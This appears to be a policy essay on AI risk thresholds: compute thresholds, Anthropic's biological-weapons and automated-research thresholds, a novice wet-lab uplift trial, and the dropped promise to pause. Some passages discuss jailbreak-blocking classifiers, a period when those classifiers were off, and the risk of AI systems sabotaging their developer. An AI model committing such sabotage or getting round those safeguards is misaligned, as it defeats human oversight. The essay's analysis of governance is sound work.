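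Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods had halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. At a threefold rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and released it about a year after EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold. The rate is uncertain, and the paper's range for the halving time, five to 14 months, implies a two-year gain of between threefold and 28-fold.

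Efficiency therefore gives regulators a reason to lower the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that regulators need the power to revise it quickly. But developers also keep training larger models, which is a reason to raise it. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Enforcing duties on so many models could overstretch the authorities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

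A threshold meant to track a fixed dangerous ability has to fall over time, while one meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise, so no single revision can serve both purposes. If 10^25 was the right threshold for a dangerous ability in December 2023, and the compute needed to reach that ability falls threefold each year, the equivalent in October 2026 is about 4.5 × 10^23. That is less than five times the 10^23 at which the European Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose, so the threshold would cover a large share of commercial language models. Raising it to 10^26 to pick out the most advanced models would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and every other model between 10^25 and 10^26, even though those models would be no less capable than before.

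Ability also comes increasingly from sources that the original count did not consider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Reinforcement learning and "test-time compute", the computation used to run a model, have both grown in relative importance. The laws do cover reinforcement learning. California names it in its definition, and the Commission counts all computation that directly updates a model's parameters. But a small amount of reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, made by adding reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest reasoning models available, and R1 almost certainly remained below 10^25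 FLOP.

None of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares addresses test-time compute. Counting it in advance would be difficult because customers decide how much to use on each problem after the model is on sale.

Distillation leaves another gap. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model that it never sells, then uses that model to teach a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger one, so the smaller model falls below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it. *Beyond Training* also reports Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to reach frontier capability under a training threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or expanding a smaller one. The Commission's counting rules partly cover these two methods, because a developer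 that builds existing weights into a new model must add the compute that produced them.

A model trained with more compute is sometimes less capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released some months earlier, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have paid more attention to the weaker one. The case does not show that scale has stopped mattering, since Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. OpenAI has published neither total. Even when developers do report totals, no regime has an independent technical means of checking that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of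 AI Compute*.

### What a first filter can do

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that Hooker had raised relevant problems, but argued that she had misjudged what these thresholds can and should do and had inaccurately described the laws that already used them. They see a compute threshold as only a first filter, and Koessler and colleagues credit both Biden's order and the AI Act with mostly using it that way.

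The defence of compute thresholds works best for advance notice, since developers plan large training runs months ahead. No benchmark can give a regulator that warning. The regulator only needs to know that a large new model is coming, so an error of 30 per cent in the compute estimate hardly matters, and neither does the loose link between compute and danger.

Compute thresholds also spare small developers the heavier duties. A university group that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP can quickly establish that it falls below the threshold, without paying for dangerous-capability tests. Some models above the threshold will turn out to be harmless, but the EU lets their developers contest the classification, and a mistaken classification mainly means extra paperwork.

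The compute threshold is much less reliable as a sign that models below it are safe, because efficiency, distillation and test-time compute have weakened the link between training compute and capability. The EU's threshold misses both DeepSeek's R1 and ESM3, which a careful regulator would want to examine. The Commission can make up for this by using its power to designate such models, but only if its staff look for them, so the threshold saves them less work than it seems to.

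Compute is weaker still as a trigger for stopping development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes this use on the grounds that compute is objective, allows early intervention and is a pragmatic substitute for risks nobody can yet quantify. A cap could slow the largest training runs. But to hold back a particular ability, the authorities would have to lower the cap to about a ninth of its level every two years at the threefold yearly rate, and each cut would apply the cap to more developers with cheaper hardware. They would also ban models whose abilities they had not tested.

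### Benchmarks, spending and moving lines

Of the links between training compute and danger, the one between compute and performance has weakened most. A threshold based on measured performance would not rely on it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. They acknowledge that very few systems would be in scope if progress slowed, and that a narrow model could have dangerous abilities in one field while scoring poorly overall. They suggest using several thresholds, some based on specific risks, and covering any system that meets at least one.

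The AI Act already allows the European Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines also mention benchmarks as a possible future test of whether a model is general-purpose.

Spending and revenue are easier to audit than training compute. The New York legislature's 2025 bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A fixed sum buys more computation each year as chips improve, so the computation needed to reach a spending threshold rises without any revision to the law. The threshold therefore continues to exclude small developers, but it becomes worse at catching capable models that are cheap to train. California's revenue test misses a new laboratory that has billions in investment but no product, and so no revenue. These tests identify companies that can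 afford to comply, which brings them close to entity-based regulation, where duties apply to the developer as an organisation.

Regulators could also set the compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of its compute. The threshold would then rise automatically, and the number of models above it would probably grow more slowly than under a fixed one. This suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative. But a relative threshold would not track danger, because a model that could assist a bioterrorist in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it is far behind the frontier and below the threshold.

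## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

Anthropic based one of its thresholds on whether a model can help a bioterrorist, because a model that can is dangerous however little computation went into training it. In May 2025, the company applied the safeguards that go with this threshold to its newest model, Claude Opus 4, without knowing whether the model had crossed it, and it still did not know nine months later.

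### What counted as a crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect days before that decision. It calls the threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Assessors compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. They assume the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

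Comparing every model with a fixed 2023 baseline has the advantage of capturing cumulative improvement. If assessors compared each model only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model crossing the threshold. But Anthropic admits that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice, and assessors cannot give a control group the internet as it was then.

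The policy is less successful at defining the threshold. Anthropic put no number on "significantly" and wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would worry it. The published definitions also differ. The policy's summary requires that the model help people both to create or obtain weapons and to deploy them, while the appendix requires help with only one of these. A model that was useful only for obtaining a weapon would meet the appendix's definition but arguably not the summary's.

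Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, the company had to map the likely routes to an attack, including the steps where attackers get stuck, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. Finally, staff had to forecast informally how much the test results might improve before the next round.

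The policy therefore required precautionary activation. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company could not rule out the risk.

### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to start putting them in place anyway because it expected that future models might soon need them.

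When Anthropic released Opus 4, it announced that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required ASL-3 safeguards, but applied them as a precaution. It later explained that the model had done better in its evaluations, so it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training develop biological weapons. One of those evaluations was a controlled study of novices working on how to acquire a biological weapon. *Dual-Use Risk*, a secondary summary, reports that using AI led to a 2.53-fold improvement and that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 based on this result.

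The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor users' inputs and the model's outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably extract long chains of dangerous advice, and did not try to block every isolated fact. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a thief a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

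Anthropic had started preparing safeguards early, so the time it still needed to install them (L in the margin formula) was almost zero. It could therefore act on an inconclusive result, whereas a company with nothing ready would have had to hold back a finished model for months on the same evidence.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its own framework, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies acted on a suspicion even though their thresholds differ in wording and baseline, which suggests that Anthropic's wording doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

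### What the laboratory trial found

Written tests cannot show whether a novice could carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

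Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. The only laboratory training they received was in safety, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The tasks involved no dangerous pathogen, but together they modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

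Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group (five people). AI seems to have helped more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

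Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

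The low completion rates also limit what that comparison can show. It is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who thought before the trial that a doubling and no effect were equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40 per cent after learning only that the trial found no significant difference. For a tripling, the figure would be about 22 per cent.

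Anthropic's policy also gives no figure for how large an effect would count as "significant help". The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* provides one point of comparison. Its forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Hong and colleagues' estimates for mid-2025 models fall well below fivefold. But the trial covered eight weeks of separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, whereas the policy concerns an attacker who has up to a year and may also need help with acquisition and deployment.

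The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can use photographs to help diagnose a failed experiment. Yet people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

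Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security by treating "tacit knowledge", the skill people acquire only by practice, as a barrier to building weapons. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The trial offers mixed evidence for their argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, but almost nobody in either group completed the whole sequence.

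### Whether this was Anthropic's trial, and why it came too late

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", which it did not name, and that the results remained ambiguous. This was probably Hong and colleagues' trial, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. The researchers thank four Anthropic employees for help with the design. However, on 24 February, six days after the date on their paper, Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025, described the results of a randomised trial as still forthcoming. He may have written that passage earlier or meant a different trial.

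Whichever trial it was, Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial received GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. By the time the paper appeared six months later, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

One of the trial's organisers explains the delay in a post published by METR (2026). Preparing and running the study took four people more than a year, while developers usually release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it. Finding people who can run such a study well is harder than funding it. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the organiser's figure for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for AI models.

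The organiser proposes a trial about every six months, with quick tests for each model in between. The trials would show how well the quick tests predict real help to novices. The proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse, because the company must be able to tighten safeguards if a later trial goes badly.

### The grey zone

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But it says these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high either, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity".

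An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning it could significantly help a novice make a weapon. They give it a written test that 95 per cent of dangerous models would pass. But 60 per cent of harmless models would also pass, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding a beginner through it.

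Imagine 200 such models, half of them dangerous.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95 | 60 | 95 / 155 = 61% |
| Fail | 5 | 40 | 5 / 45 = 11% |

Failing the test is very reassuring because it cuts the probability of danger from 50 to 11 per cent, but passing raises it only to 61 per cent, which is far from proof of danger.

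Adding more tests of the same kind has limited value. Even if the tests were independent, a model would have to pass seven of them before the probability exceeded 95 per cent. In practice they overlap, because a model that has learned the textbook material will do well on most written biology tests. The tests also provide less reassurance as models improve. Once 95 per cent of harmless models pass as well, a pass leaves the probability at 50 per cent, and evaluators rarely see a fail, which would be more informative.

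Whether 61 per cent is enough to act on depends on the decision. If missing safeguards would do five times as much harm as needless ones, a developer should apply them whenever the probability of danger exceeds one in six. It would then apply them if a model passed the test but not if it failed, so the test would be quite useful. A government deciding whether to restrict a whole industry could do much more harm if it is wrong, so it could reasonably ask for stronger evidence than any number of written tests can provide.

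### The missing "risk line"

Karnofsky came to a similar conclusion. He led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which also dropped the company's promise to pause. At the time, he wrote that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that developers would reach early enough to avoid imposing significant risk, but late enough that a campaign for worldwide action could realistically succeed. He now thinks there may be a vast gap between no longer being able to argue that risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high.

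Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors, but its own uncertainty made its case weak. This is a serious failure for a scheme whose advocates expected people with different views of AI to agree once they saw the test results. It counts less against the idea that a threshold can make a company protect its own models.

Anthropic reports that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

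The trial organiser also favours building safeguards before anyone has proved they are necessary. Developers can then test them on real users and adjust them to block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

But in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging.

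Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. After setting aside those explained by its own teams' work or deliberate safety testing, staff read the remaining 62 suspicious conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had built the safeguards because of the threshold, but took eleven months to discover that they did not cover everyone.

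### CB-1, CB-2 and a higher bar

In 2026, Anthropic replaced the old categories with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons. It keeps most of the old wording about people with basic technical backgrounds, but requires that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model had "likely" crossed CB-1, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time. The ASL-3 safeguards already covered this danger, so the firmer judgment did not require new protections. With those safeguards in place, Anthropic considered the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

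CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce such weapons. It rated the risk as low but substantially uncertain.

By the summer, both the assessment and the threshold had changed. CB-2 had previously covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires that a model be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In Mythos 5's system card in June, Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help the relevant groups but did not meet the new definition. It reported the same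 about its models in August, as The Next Web noted.

The new wording is more precise because it specifies the team, its resources and the kind of expert the model must replace. It also sets a higher bar. Under the old wording, Anthropic could hardly have said that its models might provide significant help but had not crossed the threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but the company made it as its models were approaching the old threshold, and outsiders have little evidence for judging whether that threshold was too low.

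CB-2 matters because skilled attackers can do more harm than novices, and stopping them requires different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons work. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The American broadcaster WDBO reported that Anthropic said it had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because those models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user.

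That judgement is harder to check than the one about novices. The trial organiser expects studies of expert teams to be much more difficult, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define. Such studies would also need stricter oversight, since researchers would be testing whether AI can help skilled people design something dangerous.

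## Anthropic's automated-research threshold and the dropped promise to pause

Between March 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic also made four changes to the definition of its threshold for AI systems that can do AI research. Such systems could speed up the development of their own successors, and capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could test them. In February 2026, the company withdrew the promise to pause that had given the threshold its force.

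### How the definition changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication but none for AI research and development (R&D). In October 2024, the company reduced the replication threshold to a checkpoint that would lead to more testing, because it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI R&D, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

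| Definition | What counts as a crossing | What an assessor must measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 (March 2025) | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Whether the model can do every part of a junior job, with no colleague filling the gaps |
| AI R&D-5 (March 2025) | The effective compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 | Growth in computation and methods across all leading developers |
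| Version 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | The pace of progress, and how much of it the model could bring about |
| Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Performance and cost across a whole research staff, or the pace of progress and its causes |

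AI R&D-4 is hard to test for because it concerns a job. A junior researcher chooses which experiment to run next, notices when a result looks wrong and stays with a project for months. Anthropic used the checkpoint as a shortcut, by then defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic could rule out any model that failed these tasks, but one that passed might still be far from able to replace a researcher, and nobody had an equally simple way to test whether it could.

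On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it had warned in the system cards for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. A crossing would have required a similar report, so publishing this one partly activated the threshold's requirements as a precaution.

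AI R&D-5 has a number attached to it. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after training were worth another threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two average years of progress would therefore multiply effective compute by 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Squaring the yearly figure also magnifies any error in it. The factor of 2.8 comes from Ho and colleagues' work on algorithmic progress. Their range for the halving time, five to 14 months, would put the threshold between about 4,400-fold and 500-fold. The threefold factor was only an informal estimate.

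Nobody could detect this crossing by examining one model, because it depends on how fast the best model in the world improves over a year. An assessor who waited to observe that growth could confirm the crossing only after it had happened. Anthropic also allowed for a projection, but the trigger would then rest on a forecast that depends on training runs rivals may not disclose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with a single one, the compression of two years of progress into one year. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5 this way. So Anthropic removed the lower threshold and kept the higher one, two weeks after describing the lower one as increasingly hard to rule out.

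This has a reasonable defence. Anthropic had explained in May 2025 that the danger behind AI R&D-4 was mostly that AI systems might sabotage the company from within. Version 3.0 gave this danger its own category, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. A model can meet that description long before it can replace a researcher. But the duty is weaker. Anthropic previously had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It now promises to describe the risks and its monitoring, and says only that it expects to be able to argue that its systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage.

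Readers soon noticed that compressing two years into one could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic settled on the first meaning, which is much harder to meet because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments.

Under the July revision, AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets other obstacles to progress. Suppose that shortages of chips and data would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools restored it. The pace would be double what it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. To cross the threshold, the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic reasons that when AI only makes up for other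 obstacles, the trend may continue without speeding up.

That is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process. But a model that can do half of a leading laboratory's research is just as attractive to thieves, and just as able to interfere with its successors, whether or not a chip shortage hides its effect. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

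### Three readings from 2026

Anthropic's figures show AI quickly taking over its research work. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

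The pace of progress in the field has not doubled over the same period. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate, using data up to December 2025, was about 15 points a year.

These figures are compatible because they measure different stages of the same process. Code is an input to research, and writing it takes only part of a researcher's time. If coding takes a fraction s of the work and AI makes it k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

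1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI makes it five times faster, they work about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they would work only about 1.7 times as fast. In this illustrative example, a company could hand over nearly all its coding to AI without doubling its output. The automation index is closer to a measure of research itself because it tracks who leads the work, but it doesn't measure whether AI-led projects are as valuable as those led by people. Epoch's index measures results, but it depends on models that developers have let others test, so it may miss a recent acceleration inside a company.

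Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that its index had risen about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The pace had therefore almost doubled while Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code, and it has barely changed since. This supports Anthropic's decision to ask what caused a doubling, because more spending or a new training method could also produce one. But the July wording also makes the threshold harder to meet. If Anthropic uses the recent pace as its baseline, Epoch's index would have to rise by roughly 28 points a year to meet it.

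### Whether any date could count as the crossing

Models take over research tasks one after another, and the people who remain do different work. AI R&D-4 might have had a clear date if Anthropic had instead handed a junior researcher's whole job to a model all at once. The date when models take over the last task is not very useful, because if AI did 90 per cent of the research in almost no time, the staff could already get through up to ten times as much, although the model would still not have "fully" replaced anyone.

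The doubled-progress test is meant to catch this situation, but it doesn't give a natural date either. The pace of progress is an average over a period, and a doubling that lasts three months may be noise. Because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects, the official date would be the day its executives accepted a forecast. As of early October 2026, the company appears not to have announced that it has crossed the threshold.

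A rule can still work if its threshold is arbitrary, as a legal alcohol limit is. Anthropic could have committed to tightening internal monitoring once the share of AI-led research reached 10 per cent, and its own index would have passed that point between February and August 2026. An outsider would have to check the ratings, but this threshold would come early and be much easier to measure than a doubling of progress. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. The difficulty of dating AI's takeover of research is therefore a weaker argument against early thresholds than against the late, far-reaching one the company chose.

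### The cost of declaring a crossing

Under version 2.1 of the old policy, declaring that a model had reached AI R&D-5 would have required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing its weights. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that level, or the equivalent one for state weapons programmes, within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could not build that security in time unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

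Karnofsky wrote that this put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. In his view, a declaration would have greatly damaged the company with little public benefit, since other developers would carry on. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements. He had been arguing for a new policy for about a year, so his account supports a change he wanted. But it also casts doubt on his employer's earlier assessments, which gives him a reason not to exaggerate.

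Even an unbiased assessor would need more evidence to trigger a pause than to require safeguards. In the earlier biology test example, missing safeguards did five times as much harm as needless ones, so a one-in-six chance of danger was enough to justify them. Suppose that a needless pause does ten times as much harm as needless safeguards, while the harm from failing to act stays the same. The developer should then pause only if the probability of danger exceeds 10/15, or two in three. The model in that example had a 61 per cent chance of being dangerous after it passed the test, which is enough for safeguards but not for a pause. A self-interested developer would demand even stronger evidence before pausing.

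A threshold that triggers severe consequences therefore needs a better test than one that triggers mild ones, but Anthropic had attached its most burdensome duties to the threshold it was least able to measure.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under one form of pause in version 2.1, if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company would not train others of equal or greater ability. It would monitor models during training and stop if one reached that level.

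Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. It also stopped listing safeguards for future AI Safety Levels and turned protection against state-level theft into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and its internal channels for reporting violations, and it added public safety goals and regular risk reports.

The policy also still includes two promises to delay, both of which depend on the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past that threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make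 a strong case for safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic most fears. The second promise is also fragile because it requires every relevant competitor to be careful. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only about a third. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for either promise are met.

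GovAI describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and by July its policy included a statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

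The margin formula implies that a developer that drops a promise to pause should set its trigger lower. Anthropic dropped the promise but, for automated research, kept only the higher of its two triggers. The separate sabotage category partly compensates, but it provides reporting and monitoring rather than a commitment to stop.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the grey zone had weakened its public case for action, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it expected that a single company would find the requirements at higher levels very hard to meet. On the last point, it cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could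 easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Only the first of these reasons is about locating danger. Even if a perfect test had shown that a model had crossed AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have faced rivals that did not pause and security requirements it could not meet. Better measurement would therefore probably not have kept Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, though it might have helped indirectly, because governments are more likely to act on clear evidence.

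### The dispute over the promise

Some critics object that a company isn't really committed to a policy it can revise once the policy starts to constrain it. The policy's history partly supports them. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

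Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using this exception. It stated that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and so avoided the public admission that the exception would have required. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily take the promise as binding, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. He argues that a change at the last moment would have sent a worse signal, and that an announcement that Anthropic was using its exception would have alarmed nobody. He also denies that the company could revise its policy whenever it liked, since this revision took a year of effort.

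The two GovAI researchers began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and became more positive. They think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning. But they had already doubted the company would pause. In their view, it could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and relied on the exception, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer dropping it openly because relying on the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

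They still think the replacement relies too much on Anthropic's own account of itself, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone with little sacrifice, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability level. Neither would require anyone to determine exactly when AI research had become automated.

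Other critics blame competition and a lack of political will. Some of them had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises, and were more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to take the absence of regulation as given. GovAI similarly argues that if only regulation can solve the problem of careless rivals, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. Karnofsky replies that he would welcome strict rules for everyone but sees little interest in them. He adds that telling regulators companies won't follow such rules alone is at least truthful.

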